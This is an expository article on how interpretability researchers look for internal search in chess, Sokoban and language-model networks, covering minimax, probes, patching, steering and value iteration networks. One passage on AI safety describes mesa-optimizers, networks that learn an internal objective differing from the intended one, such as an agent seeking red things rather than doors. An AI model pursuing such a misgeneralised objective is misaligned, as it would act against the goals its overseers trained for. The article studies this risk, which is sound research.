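# Mechanistic signatures of search inside neural networks

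## Search, neural networks and the tools for looking inside them

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which a training process tunes until the program's outputs are good. Nobody writes down the procedure that the trained network follows, so people can train a network to play strong chess and still have little idea how it chooses its moves. The network may search, meaning that it represents several possible moves, works out where they lead and selects one by comparing the results. Or it may rely on heuristics, learned rules that map features of the current position to a move without working out any consequences. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain networks from their internal computations. Some of them look for signatures of search, which are internal structures that would be evidence that a network searches.

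Watching the moves may not settle the matter, because a network that searches and a network that applies heuristics can play the same move. Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described two machines that would both play perfectly. One works through every possible continuation to the end of the game. The other holds a "dictionary" with an entry for every possible position, and looks up the right move. If the calculations of the first machine fill the dictionary of the second, the two play identically for ever, and no record of their games could reveal which is which. (Neither is buildable. Shannon put the number of positions at roughly 10^43 and the number of continuations at 10^120, so that a machine checking one continuation every microsecond would need over 10^90 years for its first move.)

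Real networks are far too small to hold such a dictionary, so a network that does not search must rely on rules that each cover many positions. Testing a network on unfamiliar positions may expose gaps in its rules, but some rules have no gaps. In Nim, for example, players take matches from piles. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another, and every column contains an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Anyone who knows this rule can play perfectly by looking only one move ahead, so flawless Nim is not evidence of deep search.

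### Choosing a move from a game tree

For chess, which has no such rule, Shannon proposed a compromise of looking a few moves ahead and then estimating the value of the resulting position. His function *f* adds up White's pieces (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn), subtracts half a point for each weak pawn, and adds a tenth of a point for each available move. It then subtracts the same total for Black.

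In his worked example, White has three candidate moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes a tree with nine end positions, or leaves. The program applies *f* to estimate the value of every leaf, then works backwards. Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so each of White's moves is worth only the lowest of its three leaves. These minima are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1. In symbols, if *P*ᵢⱼ is the position after White's move *i* and Black's reply *j*, White chooses the *i* with the largest value of minⱼ *f*(*P*ᵢⱼ). A search two moves deep for each side alternates the same operations, max min max min, backing the values up from the leaves to the present position. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, looked at least 12 single moves ahead before it applied its own evaluation.

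A chess program should apply *f* only to quiet positions. Halfway through an exchange of queens, White is briefly a queen ahead, and *f* would give White a winning advantage that disappears one move later. So a program that searches still depends on a heuristic, and the search determines which positions the heuristic is applied to. For a trained network, the question is whether it does more than apply heuristics to the current position.

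A program can look ahead without searching. Look-ahead means using information about future moves or states to choose the present move, and it may follow only a single line. In Shannon's tree, a program that follows one White move to Black's best reply has looked ahead, but it has searched only once it compares the resulting +1 with the −7 and the −6. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela, the transformer network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. They list among their limitations that they examined look-ahead along one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several.

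Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, draw a similar distinction for an agent that plays this box-pushing puzzle. They define a plan as a sequence of actions that the agent intends to take, and a search algorithm as one that goes through many plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and picks the best. A network could hold a plan without having compared it with others, for instance because it learned in training that a certain arrangement of pieces goes with a certain sequence of moves. They call this a multi-step heuristic, and they could not rule it out for their agent.

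### The parts of a network

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple further operation and passes the results to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The intermediate results, called activations, change with each input. One run from input to output is a forward pass. The Sokoban agent has 1.29 million weights and Leela has 109 million.

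Language models are mostly transformers, and so is the version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words, in a language model) and keeps a separate list of numbers for each. Every layer reads this list and updates it. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, describe the sequence of these states at one token, one state per layer, as the residual stream, the model's running state for that token. Information crosses from one token to another through attention heads, components that work out for each pair of tokens how much the one should draw from the other. In a language model a token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. Leela has no such restriction, and its tokens are the 64 squares of the board. Each of its 360 attention heads therefore computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention values in a forward pass,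 and a researcher can ask what passes from the square h4 to the square g6. At the end, a policy head turns the final state into probabilities for the legal moves and a value head gives the predicted result of the game. (These output parts have nothing to do with attention heads beyond the name.)

Networks that process images or grids are often convolutional. A convolutional layer applies each of its small patterns of weights at every place on the grid, and each pattern produces a map called a channel. One channel might have high values wherever there is a wall, and another wherever a box will move left.

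The Sokoban agent, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), combines channels with recurrence. Its memory persists from one action to the next, and it repeats its computation before each action. Each repetition is called a tick. With three layers and three ticks, the agent performs nine layers' worth of sequential computation per action while storing the weights of only three.

Search reuses the same steps, so it matters whether a network can repeat a computation. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) gives reasons to doubt that transformers search within a forward pass. Information in a transformer only moves up through the layers, so there is a hard limit on how many steps can follow one another. A layer also cannot use its own output as input, so if a search needs an evaluation function at five stages, training has to produce that function five times in five different places. The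 paper also gives a reason why transformers might search. A short program that works out the consequences of opening moves can replace a book of memorised openings, and training may favour the more compact solution. The objection about reuse has little force against the DRC agent, which runs the same weights at every tick.

### Where a search can take place

Much of what people call search in AI happens outside neural networks. In Monte Carlo tree search, ordinary code keeps a tree of positions in memory and extends it in rounds. In each round, the program walks down the tree from the current position, favouring moves that have done well so far and moves it has rarely tried. It adds a new position at the edge of the tree and estimates its value, either by playing random moves to the end of the game or by running a neural network on it. Then it adds the result to the running totals of every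 position along the path. When time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often.

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero uses a neural network to guide a tree search. Jenner and colleagues removed the tree search to study the network alone. The network had learned from records of tree searches guided by an earlier model, so training pushed it to reach in one pass the choices that a search had reached over many rounds, without specifying how.

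A language model can also write out a search as it goes, because it produces text one token at a time, with a new forward pass for each token. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes two approaches developed at Google DeepMind. In external search, code runs Monte Carlo tree search around a language model that supplies the positions, legal moves and value estimates. This system reached grandmaster level in chess while considering between about 100 and 1,000 moves per decision. In internal search, the researchers trained the model on game trees written out as text, up to three moves deep, and the model then wrote its own tree before naming its move.

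"Internal" here means only that no outside program runs the search. The model writes the search tree in its output, over many tokens and as many forward passes. This written record is called a search trace, and anyone can read it, just as anyone can inspect the code of a tree search. When a network searches within a single forward pass, or a recurrent network searches over its ticks before it acts, the only record is its activations, and reading those requires special tools.

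### Probes, patching, ablation and steering

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a specific piece of information from a network's activations. To test whether a chess network represents its own next-but-one move, researchers collect activations from thousands of positions, label each with that move, and fit the classifier. If it does well on positions outside its training set, the activations contain that information. A sensible control, which Jenner and colleagues used, is to train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights to check that the probe is not solving the task by itself.

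Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but cannot show that the network depends on it. A probe may also pick up something correlated with its target. NicholasKees and janus give the example of a "king safety" probe that might really be reading the number of pieces on the board.

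Networks often contain information they don't use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a model's activations into separate features and sorted them by whether the probe, the model's output or both relied on them. Removing the shared features changed the model's answers far more often than removing those that only the probe relied on. Networks can also use information that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both mismatches in image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the activations for the parts of the image that held the objects, but altering those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, altering the activations for those parts flipped the answer, though probes recovered little about the count. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks the information.

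Activation patching replaces one activation with its value from another input. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model continues "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The experimenter records the activations on the Eiffel Tower sentence, then runs the Colosseum sentence with one activation replaced by its recorded value. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation carried the information that distinguishes the two sentences.

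Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of the swap matters. Putting an activation from the normal run into a run on an altered input tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Putting an altered activation into the normal run tests whether the original was necessary. If an output needs both of two components, restoring only one does not recover it, but corrupting either one breaks it. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one recovers the output, and corrupting only one does not break it.

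If patching an activation has a large effect, the activation carries some difference between the two inputs that matters to the output. Patching cannot reveal mechanisms that treat both inputs alike, or what the same activation does on other kinds of input. Researchers looking for search therefore need to choose the pair carefully. Jenner and colleagues wanted chess positions that differ in a small detail with large consequences several moves later, a detail that look-ahead should pick up and shallow heuristics should mostly miss.

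Ablation is a cruder method, in which the experimenter removes a component, usually by setting its activations to zero, and observes how the network's behaviour changes. This shows whether a behaviour depends on the component but not what the component contributed, because zeroing destroys everything it carried and may push the network into a state that it never otherwise enters. Substituting the component's average value is a little less disruptive. A small effect does not prove that a component is inactive. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that take over when the usual ones fail, and cite a study in which the backups made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

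Steering adds a chosen direction *v* to a network's activations, replacing a state *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength. If *v* comes from a probe for "the box goes left" and adding it makes the box go left, the direction can cause the behaviour. Steering alone cannot show that the network produces the behaviour this way without intervention.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered one language model towards putting verbs into the past tense and another towards translating into Spanish. The vectors that worked were, respectively, 77 and 26 times as large as the change in activation that normally accompanies the task. Vectors the size of that normal change had almost no effect.

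In the same paper, Shih and colleagues ran a better test. They trained language models to track a hidden state through a sequence of operations, edited that state inside the network, and checked whether the next operation acted on the edited value. It did in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. The equivalent test for a planning network would be to change one future move in its activations and see whether the rest of the plan changes to fit. Finding only that an edit makes one action more likely would be much weaker evidence.

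### Learned search as a safety question

Some of the interest in finding search inside networks comes from AI safety. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or the like for those that score high on an objective that the system itself represents. The definition depends on internal structure, not behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search; its designer did the optimizing. If training produces a network that is an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer, and they worry that it may optimize where nobody meant it to, or for the wrong objective. Their example is an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Among blue doors and other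 red objects, it might go to the doors or to whatever is red. Showing that a network is a mesa-optimizer therefore requires finding the search inside it. Hubinger and colleagues also assume that search is enough structure to give a system a coherent objective, though they concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

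## Four signatures of search and what can imitate them

The definition of search suggests four signatures to look for inside a network. The network should represent several candidates at once, where a candidate is any move, path or word it could choose. It should hold a value estimate for each candidate, an internal measure of how good the outcome would be. It should contain a selection circuit that compares the candidates and picks one. And it should show iterated updates, meaning that it repeatedly applies the same kind of step to an internal state to account for consequences further ahead. Each signature has an imitation, a structure that may look the same under a probe but involves no search, so each needs a test that can tell the two apart.

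### A tree with two moves

A player must choose between moves A and B. After A, the opponent has two replies, which lead to positions worth 3 and −2 to the player. After B, the replies lead to positions worth 1 and 0. By the minimax rule of Shannon's example, A is worth −2 and B is worth 0, so the player should choose B. A greedy rule that picks the move leading to the highest-valued position chooses A, because of the 3. If the −2 becomes a 4, A is worth 3 and the minimax choice changes to A, while the greedy choice remains A.

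The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) presents minimax as a short recursive function that evaluates one branch at a time. A network could get the same values by processing all the branches in parallel, so the order of evaluation matters less here than the size of the tree. A tree with *w* moves at each position and a depth of *d* moves has *w*^*d* leaves, or 729 million for 30 moves at a depth of 6. A network cannot represent that many leaves separately, so any search inside a chess network has to be selective.

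For the small tree, an idealised network could hold each stage in its own layer:

| Layer | Contents | With the leaf at −2 | With the leaf at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Value of each reply | A: 3, −2; B: 1, 0 | A: 3, 4; B: 1, 0 |
| 2 | Value of each move (the lower of its replies) | A: −2; B: 0 | A: 3; B: 0 |
| 3 | Comparison (A minus B) | −2 | 3 |
| Output | Choice | B | A |

Activation patching can check this layout. If an experimenter replaces the layer 1 activation for the −2 with the one from a run where the leaf is 4, the later layers should change to match the right-hand column, and B's value should stay at 0. Patching the same leaf activation after layer 2 has read it should do nothing, because A's value already reflects the −2. After that, the experimenter has to edit A's value to flip the choice.

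A flip does not prove minimax, though, because a rule that averages the replies gives A and B 0.5 each in the original tree and also prefers A once the leaf is 4. Raising the 3 to 9 in the original tree separates the two rules. Averaging then values A at 3.5 and chooses it, while minimax still values A at −2 and chooses B. More generally, if *x* is the leaf that was −2, a minimax network should represent A's value as min(3, *x*). That value rises with *x*, overtakes B when *x* passes 0, and stops rising at *x* = 3.

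### Several candidates at once

B wins in the original tree, so the evidence for this signature comes from A. Before the network selects B, a probe should be able to recover A and where it leads, and editing that representation should change later computation.

The most common imitation of considering several candidates is a spread of output probabilities. A policy head gives some probability to every legal move, even in a network that maps features of the position straight to moves, so a move's probability does not show that the network worked out anything about that move. In a position described in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), Leela gave 35.8% to a pawn capture, 28.8% to a queen move that delivers checkmate, and 26.1% to another queen move. A network that had considered none of these moves could produce the same probabilities. The researchers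 found better evidence of several candidates by tracing a separate pathway through the network for each of the three moves.

Probes can also mislead by elimination. When there are only two moves, a probe that detects "the network will play B" can name the rejected move even if the network never considered it. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, met this problem in an experiment very close to the two-move tree. Google's language model Gemma-4-31B read descriptions of small graphs in which two first actions, A and B, opened separate branches that ended in rewards. Sion tested whether the model's internal state just before its answer encoded the branch it was about to reject. The first plan was to decode the final state of that branch, but in all 300 pilot graphs this state had the smallest reward printed in the prompt, so a probe could have succeeded by picking out the smallest number. The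 experiment therefore used the second state along the rejected branch. The probe identified it in both members of a pair of related graphs in 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used only simple text features and the model's choice.

Sion then built matched pairs of graphs in which the model's choice and the list of candidate states stayed the same, but a different unchosen state continued the rejected branch. A decoder that uses only the unchanged parts gives the same answer for both graphs in a pair, so its accuracy cannot exceed 50%. The probe reached 52.1%, which is not significantly different from chance (*p* = 0.18), although it passed its positive controls. The result covers only one kind of probe on one model, so Sion does not conclude that the model lacks such representations.

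*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) reported a more positive result. The study compressed language models' hidden states into short codes and measured how much information the codes shared. In path-finding tasks with more than one correct route, the states before the answer carried information about a correct route that the model did not write, measured against a decoy route. The amount varied with task difficulty and model quality. The method averages over many inputs, so it cannot show which alternatives the model represented on any one of them. It also does not edit the states to test whether this information affects the answer.

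Edits to a model's internal state can also be misleading. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an experiment on a language model's written reasoning. Researchers replaced the whole state at a point just before the model mentioned one candidate answer with the state from just before it mentioned another. The swap greatly changed which candidate the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any intervention. The paper acknowledges that such a swap is almost bound to change the next mention, because the whole state contains everything the later layers need to produce it. An informative edit would change one candidate and leave the rest of the state alone.

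### A value estimate for each candidate

The estimate for A should change when A's consequences change, and overwriting the estimate should change the choice. In the example, if the experimenter raises the −2 leaf to −1, A's value should rise to −1, B's should stay at 0, and the network should still choose B. Small edits like this expose a common imitation, a single value for the whole position. The position is worth as much as its best move, so its value is 0 both before and after the edit. The larger edit to 4 is less informative because it raises both A's value and the position's value to 3.

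Leela's value head gives one value estimate per position, not one per move. The policy head gives a number for each move, but that number is a prior, which may reflect how often the move is good in similar positions. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that the policy head learns to predict how often the tree search visited each move in the training games, and that those visit counts mix an earlier network's prior with the outcomes the search found.

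A network's policy head and value head can favor different moves. Sandmann and colleagues collected puzzles in which the right move ranked first at some middle layer but not in the final output. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the value head gave better winning chances to the position after the right move than to the position after the move the policy head ranked first. A one-move search with the value head would have solved nearly all of them.

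In language models, a value for the current line of work can imitate a signature of search. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) used conversations in which a model rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule and receives +1 or −1 for each attempt. They found a direction by subtracting the average activations of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B before the rule was satisfied from those just after. On mathematics problems, steering the model down this direction made it backtrack more, and steering it up made it persist. When they trained copies of the model to prefer a particular word from a list, the preferred word scored highest along the direction in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%. This could reflect a value for each option, but steering an option's value where it appeared in the user's prompt did not make the model pick that option more often. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the direction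 reflects the model's confidence in its own trajectory and does not rank the options beforehand.

A quantity with exactly the right value may still play no part in the choice. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained transformers to find the digit at position *D* of a number *N* written in base *B*. The formula is ⌊*N*/*B*^*D*⌋ mod *B* (divide, round down and take the remainder), and its intermediate results are comparable to the −2 and 0 in the example's second layer. Probes recovered the quotient *N*/*B*^*D* with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit, and could recover much of it even from untrained networks. They read it best at the token that held *D*. Darade and Thorat then patched what the output positions read from that token. When the replacement came from an input with a different *N* or *B*, the answer never changed. When it came from an input with a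 different *D*, the answer changed to match in 99.84% of cases. The output positions therefore used only *D* from that token, even though probes could recover the quotient there.

Conversely, a leaf may influence the choice without passing through any value estimate, for instance if a large number near A simply makes A more likely. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, addressed a similar problem in language models that write "an" because the next word will be "accountant". They strengthened the internal features for the planned word while freezing the model's other features, so that any effect had to be direct. With the other features frozen, the effect was much weaker, so intermediate steps carried much of it. In the two-move tree, the experimenter could set the leaf to 4 while holding A's value at −2. If the effect runs through A's value, the network should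 still choose B.

### Comparison and selection

Nearly every network that chooses among options compares them at the end. Its last step is usually a softmax, which turns a raw score *z* for each option (a logit) into a probability: *p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ). Raising one option's score lowers the probabilities of all the others. In the chess transformer studied in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), the softmax covers 4,352 possible moves, but each logit has a meaning that doesn't depend on the other moves.

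If a network used the values −2 and 0 as logits, it would give A 12% and B 88%. With the leaf at 4, the logits would be 3 and 0, and B would fall to 5%. B's logit would be 0 in both cases, even though A would appear to have suppressed B. The test for a selection circuit is therefore whether strengthening A inside the network weakens the internal representation of B, measured before the output.

In a simple circuit of this kind, A might start at strength 1.0 and B at 1.2, with each losing half of the other's strength at every step but never falling below zero. The strengths become 0.4 and 0.7, then 0.05 and 0.5, and then A reaches zero while B stays at about 0.48. Cutting the connections between them should leave both active. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) got this result in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* when they cut such connections between two plans in the Sokoban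 agent.

Internal competition can also have causes other than search. Every attention head in a transformer uses a softmax to divide a fixed total of attention among tokens, so candidates on different tokens compete for it. Heuristics can suppress one another too. A chess network might have one rule that favours captures, another that favours king safety, and an inhibitory circuit that selects between them, without working out the consequences of any move. A selection circuit is evidence of search when the strengths it compares depend on where the candidates lead.

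### Iterated updates

Looking further ahead in a game tree means repeating Shannon's step of backing values up by one move. If V₀(*s*) is the heuristic score *f*(*s*) of a position *s*, pass *k* computes Vₖ(*s*) as the maximum of Vₖ₋₁ over the positions one move later, or the minimum on the opponent's turn. Value iteration, a related procedure for planning paths, also repeats a local update. In the two-move tree, the choice after one pass depends on the heuristic scores of the positions after A and B. Only the second pass accounts for the opponent's replies. Changing the leaf from −2 to 4 should therefore flip the choice after two passes but not after one. In a deeper tree, a more distant leaf should take more passes to affect the choice.

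*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) applied a similar test to a looped transformer, which runs the same block of layers several times. The model had to follow chains of ten facts, each leading from one entity to the next. The researchers replaced its state for an intermediate entity with a state from a chain that had a different starting entity and the same remaining steps. The later entities then changed to match the replacement, and one run of the four-layer block could carry the change across several facts. When the edit was made in any of the first four loops, the model gave the end of the altered chain as its answer in at most 0.4% of cases before the fifth loop and in 77.3% to 97.9% at the fifth. A horizon can therefore grow by more than one step per pass. However, this is an iterated update along a single chain with no rival candidates, so it is evidence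 of look-ahead but not of search.

A first guess that gradually sharpens can imitate this signature. A network could start by favouring B at 55% and reach 90% over its layers without looking any further ahead. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found something like this, mainly in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Skipping layers in the second half of the model barely affected what it computed for later tokens. Decoding the intermediate states as if they were final outputs showed that these layers mostly adjusted the probabilities of the next token. Harder mathematics questions and questions that needed more reasoning steps did not use deeper layers than easier ones. If the model had been repeating a step to look further ahead, longer problems should have used more of its depth.

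When Sandmann and colleagues read a move distribution out of each layer of Leela, its spread stayed about the same throughout, but the ranking of the moves had almost nothing in common with the final ranking until the last few layers. In one puzzle, the favourite move changed from a greedy capture to a check, then to a quiet rook move, and finally to the winning knight sacrifice. Sharpening cannot explain this sequence, but either search or heuristics of increasing complexity could. To distinguish between them, researchers need to edit a distant consequence and observe at which layer the edit starts to matter.

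Small transformers can learn a repeated step of this kind, up to a point. In *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), researchers trained transformers from scratch to find the first move towards a target in a branching graph without writing out intermediate steps. The models solved most graphs three steps deep, but their performance fell towards chance as depth or branching increased. In the models that succeeded, attention concentrated on the nodes along the path between target and source, with different layers handling different nodes.

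### Where a language model can score its candidates

Iteration is hard for a transformer because a layer cannot run again on its own output, as NicholasKees and janus point out. But a transformer runs the same weights at every token, so whether a language model can score several candidates may depend on where in its text it has to score them.

An informal experiment posted on a forum tested this with two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. Each candidate was a position and a list of digits, such as (2, [3, 2, 1]), and its value was the digit at that position, counting from zero (here, 1). The model had to name the candidate with the highest value. Both models did best when they could write out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, GPT-3.5-turbo failed, and GPT-4-turbo had some success only if the instructions came before the candidates.

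With the instructions first, the model can compute each candidate's value while reading that candidate, using the same weights each time, and the last token only has to find the largest. With the instructions last, the model has to compute all the values from memory over the few remaining tokens. To score *n* candidates in parallel at a single token, it would need *n* copies of the scoring circuit in its weights. The experiment cannot confirm this explanation because it measured only the models' answers, not their internal computation. The models also struggled to compute even one value when the instructions came last, so they may have failed at scoring the candidates rather than comparing them.

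The result suggests that values may sit at the tokens where the model read the candidates. Sion's probe read the model's state at the last token before the answer, so it would have missed values held at earlier tokens. Once a model writes out its reasoning, the final answer involves even less computation. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that when a transformer finishes its written reasoning, a shallow circuit, with a fixed number of steps, can compute its answer from the question and the text. The serial work has to happen while the model writes, so the activations at the answer may show little more than the model reading off the result.

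### Whether a search must have all four parts

NicholasKees and janus argue that a learned search may look nothing like a list of scored moves. Strong chess players remember groups of pieces as single units, which compresses the space of positions. People also search over constraints. A player under threat may ask what would deal with the threat before thinking of any particular move, so the candidates are threats and ways to meet them. A probe trained to find candidate moves would miss this search. They warn that an experiment often tests something narrower than the hypothesis the researcher cares about.

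Some methods solve problems without scoring rival plans. Backward chaining starts from the goal. In a tree where every node has one parent, walking up from the goal leads to the right first move without visiting the other branches. Constraint propagation rules out options until one is left, as when a Sudoku square must hold a 7 because its neighbours exclude every other digit. Filling in the dead ends of a maze has the same effect.

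In the two-move tree, a network could use the rule "reject any move that allows a negative result". The −2 would eliminate A, and the network would play B without having a value for B or comparing the two moves. This network would fail the tests for value estimates and comparison, but it would pass a test for iterated updates if it carried eliminations backwards through a deeper tree. Changing B's 0 to −1 would distinguish the rule from minimax, which would still prefer B, at −1, to A, at −2, while the rule would reject both.

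Whether elimination and backward chaining count as search depends on the definition. *Searching for Search (old)*, an early draft of the post by NicholasKees and janus, distinguishes selection, which tries several members of a space and gets feedback on each, from control, which follows a single path. Backward chaining in a tree is control, and constraint propagation fits neither description well. The draft also splits tree search into four parts: choosing which new option to explore, adding it to memory, evaluating it, and updating the memory with the result. It treats choosing what to explore as a separate part, whereas the four signatures would show only the resulting candidates.

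Another writer in the same forum debate tried to define search by what several methods have in common. Generating random options and keeping the best involves many candidates at a time. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, repeatedly modifies a single candidate. Binary search starts with the whole space and discards half of it at every step. A definition that covered all three was too broad to tell anyone what to look for in a network. The writer also argued that a network with a fixed number of steps can only approximate an open-ended search, and must use heuristics for the parts of that search, which blurs the line between search and heuristics. On this view, looking for a complete search may be a mistake.

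The same writer suggests looking for the steps themselves instead, such as generating, evaluating, comparing or eliminating options, because these have tighter definitions. This is also the best reason to keep the four signatures, although none is strictly necessary. A causal test of one part is informative whatever the whole turns out to be. If editing A's value flips the choice, the network evaluates A, whether it then compares or eliminates options. If the test fails, a search by scored moves becomes less likely, but backward chaining and elimination remain to be tested. A comment in the early draft sets a similar requirement for what should count as considering a future state, which is that a causal chain should lead from the activations that represent that state to those that produce the action.

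### Whether all four would be enough

Finding all four signatures would be weak evidence if researchers could choose freely how to read them. The standard way to test whether a network implements an algorithm is to map each of the algorithm's variables to a part of the network, then swap that part's contents between runs. In the example, the researcher would decide which activations stand for A's value, replace them with those from a run where A is worth 3, and check whether the network now chooses A. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network does what the algorithm predicts.

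However, a complicated enough mapping can carry out the algorithm's computation itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions and with no limit on the complexity of the mapping, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm. In experiments, non-linear mappings reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained networks with random weights. Requiring linear mappings removes this problem but risks missing whatever the network stores in a non-linear form. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) takes a more permissive view. It holds that even a strange, complicated mapping, though a poor explanation, shows a precise sense in which the network implements the algorithm, because the mapping allows someone to control the network in principle.

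The permissive view is too weak to settle whether a network searches, since it would allow minimax to be found in a network that plays at random. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a mechanistic explanation as having two components, the algorithm and its location in the network. A useful claim of search should specify both before the decisive test, stating which activations hold A's value, how to read them, and what will happen to the choice when the −2 becomes a −1, a 4 or a 40. A mapping fitted to one set of trees should then predict the effects of edits to trees that were not used in the fitting.

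A real search may also fail to determine what the network does. In the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues studied, Leela's look-ahead worked much as it does in puzzles the network solves, but later layers, which favoured safer play, overrode the result. Steering the network away from that preference recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions in a separate set of such puzzles. Every part of a search could therefore pass its tests up to the middle of the network while a heuristic still determined the final choice.

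## Networks built or proved to search

Researchers know the algorithm some networks use because they chose the weights or the wiring themselves. These networks show what the four signatures look like under ideal conditions. Such a construction proves that a network of a given size can implement search, and a few papers also prove that a specified training process arrives at such weights. Neither proof can establish that a particular trained network searches, because training may have produced a different algorithm that gives the same answers.

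### Value iteration as a neural network

Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, built a planning algorithm into a network that finds routes across a map. The algorithm, value iteration, gives every cell *s* a value *V*(*s*) and every action *a* in that cell a value *Q*ₐ(*s*):

*Q*ₐ(*s*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ*V*(*s*′)

*V*(*s*) = maxₐ *Q*ₐ(*s*)

Here *s*′ is the cell the action leads to, *r*(*s*, *a*) is the immediate reward, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Every *V* starts at 0. Each pass through the two formulas spreads the rewards back by one cell.

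Take a grid with two rows of three cells. The agent starts at the top left. To its right is a cell worth 2, and at the bottom right is a goal worth 10. Entering either one ends the run. Below the start is an empty cell *x*, and between *x* and the goal is another empty cell, *y*. With γ = 0.9, the passes go as follows:

| Pass | *V*(*y*) | *V*(*x*) | Start: value of going right | Start: value of going down | Choice |
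|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Right |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 0 | Right |
| 3 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 8.1 | Down |

The goal is three moves away, so its reward takes three passes to affect the choice. If an experimenter lowered the goal's reward to 2, going down would be worth only 1.62 at the third pass, and the agent would go right.

The network does this arithmetic with a convolutional layer that has one channel per action. Each action leads to a neighbouring cell, so a 3 × 3 pattern of weights is enough to compute *Q*ₐ at every cell at once. Taking the maximum across the channels gives *V*, which is fed back through the same layer, with the same weights, for *K* passes. Tamar and colleagues chose *K* in proportion to the size of the grid so that information from the goal could reach every cell. A final ordinary layer reads the action values at the agent's cell and turns them into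 move probabilities. All four signatures are visible, with the candidates and their value estimates in the channels, selection in the maximum, and iteration in the loop.

Training sets the reward map and the weights that represent the effects of moves, so the wiring alone does not determine what the network's values mean. Tamar and colleagues plotted the learned maps and found that the reward was strongly negative at obstacles, strongly positive at the goal and slightly negative elsewhere. The values rose towards the goal along paths around the obstacles. On unfamiliar 28 × 28 maps, the network reached the goal 97% of the time, against 74.2% for a standard convolutional network. A test of single moves would barely have distinguished the two, since the error rate in predicting an expert's next move was 11% for the first network and 13% for the standard one.

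An ordinary network of the same depth could represent the same computation, but it would have to learn each pass separately. When Tamar and colleagues let the weights differ from pass to pass, success on 16 × 16 maps fell from 99.3% to 95.6% with all the training data and from 98.2% to 91.9% with a fifth of it. This supports NicholasKees and janus's argument that search is harder to learn when a network has to learn the same step in several places.

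A network built to plan may still plan badly. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) traced one fault to the planning formula, which allows every action in every cell. The trained network did not fully learn to rule out impossible moves, and the agent often got stuck at a spot that had too high a value compared with its neighbours. Long distances are also a problem, because a 100 × 100 maze can take thousands of planning steps. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, solved mazes of that size after giving the network a richer model of the effects of moves and adding connections that skip layers, which make very deep networks trainable.

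### Doubling the horizon in a transformer

Attention can closely approximate a maximum over actions, which transformers have no built-in operation to compute. *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (2026) gives explicit weights for a two-layer transformer that updates action values from recorded experience in its input. The first layer takes a softmax-weighted average of the values of the possible next actions. For values of 2 and 8.1, this average is about 8.09 with a moderately sharp softmax. The second layer uses the average to update the action values.

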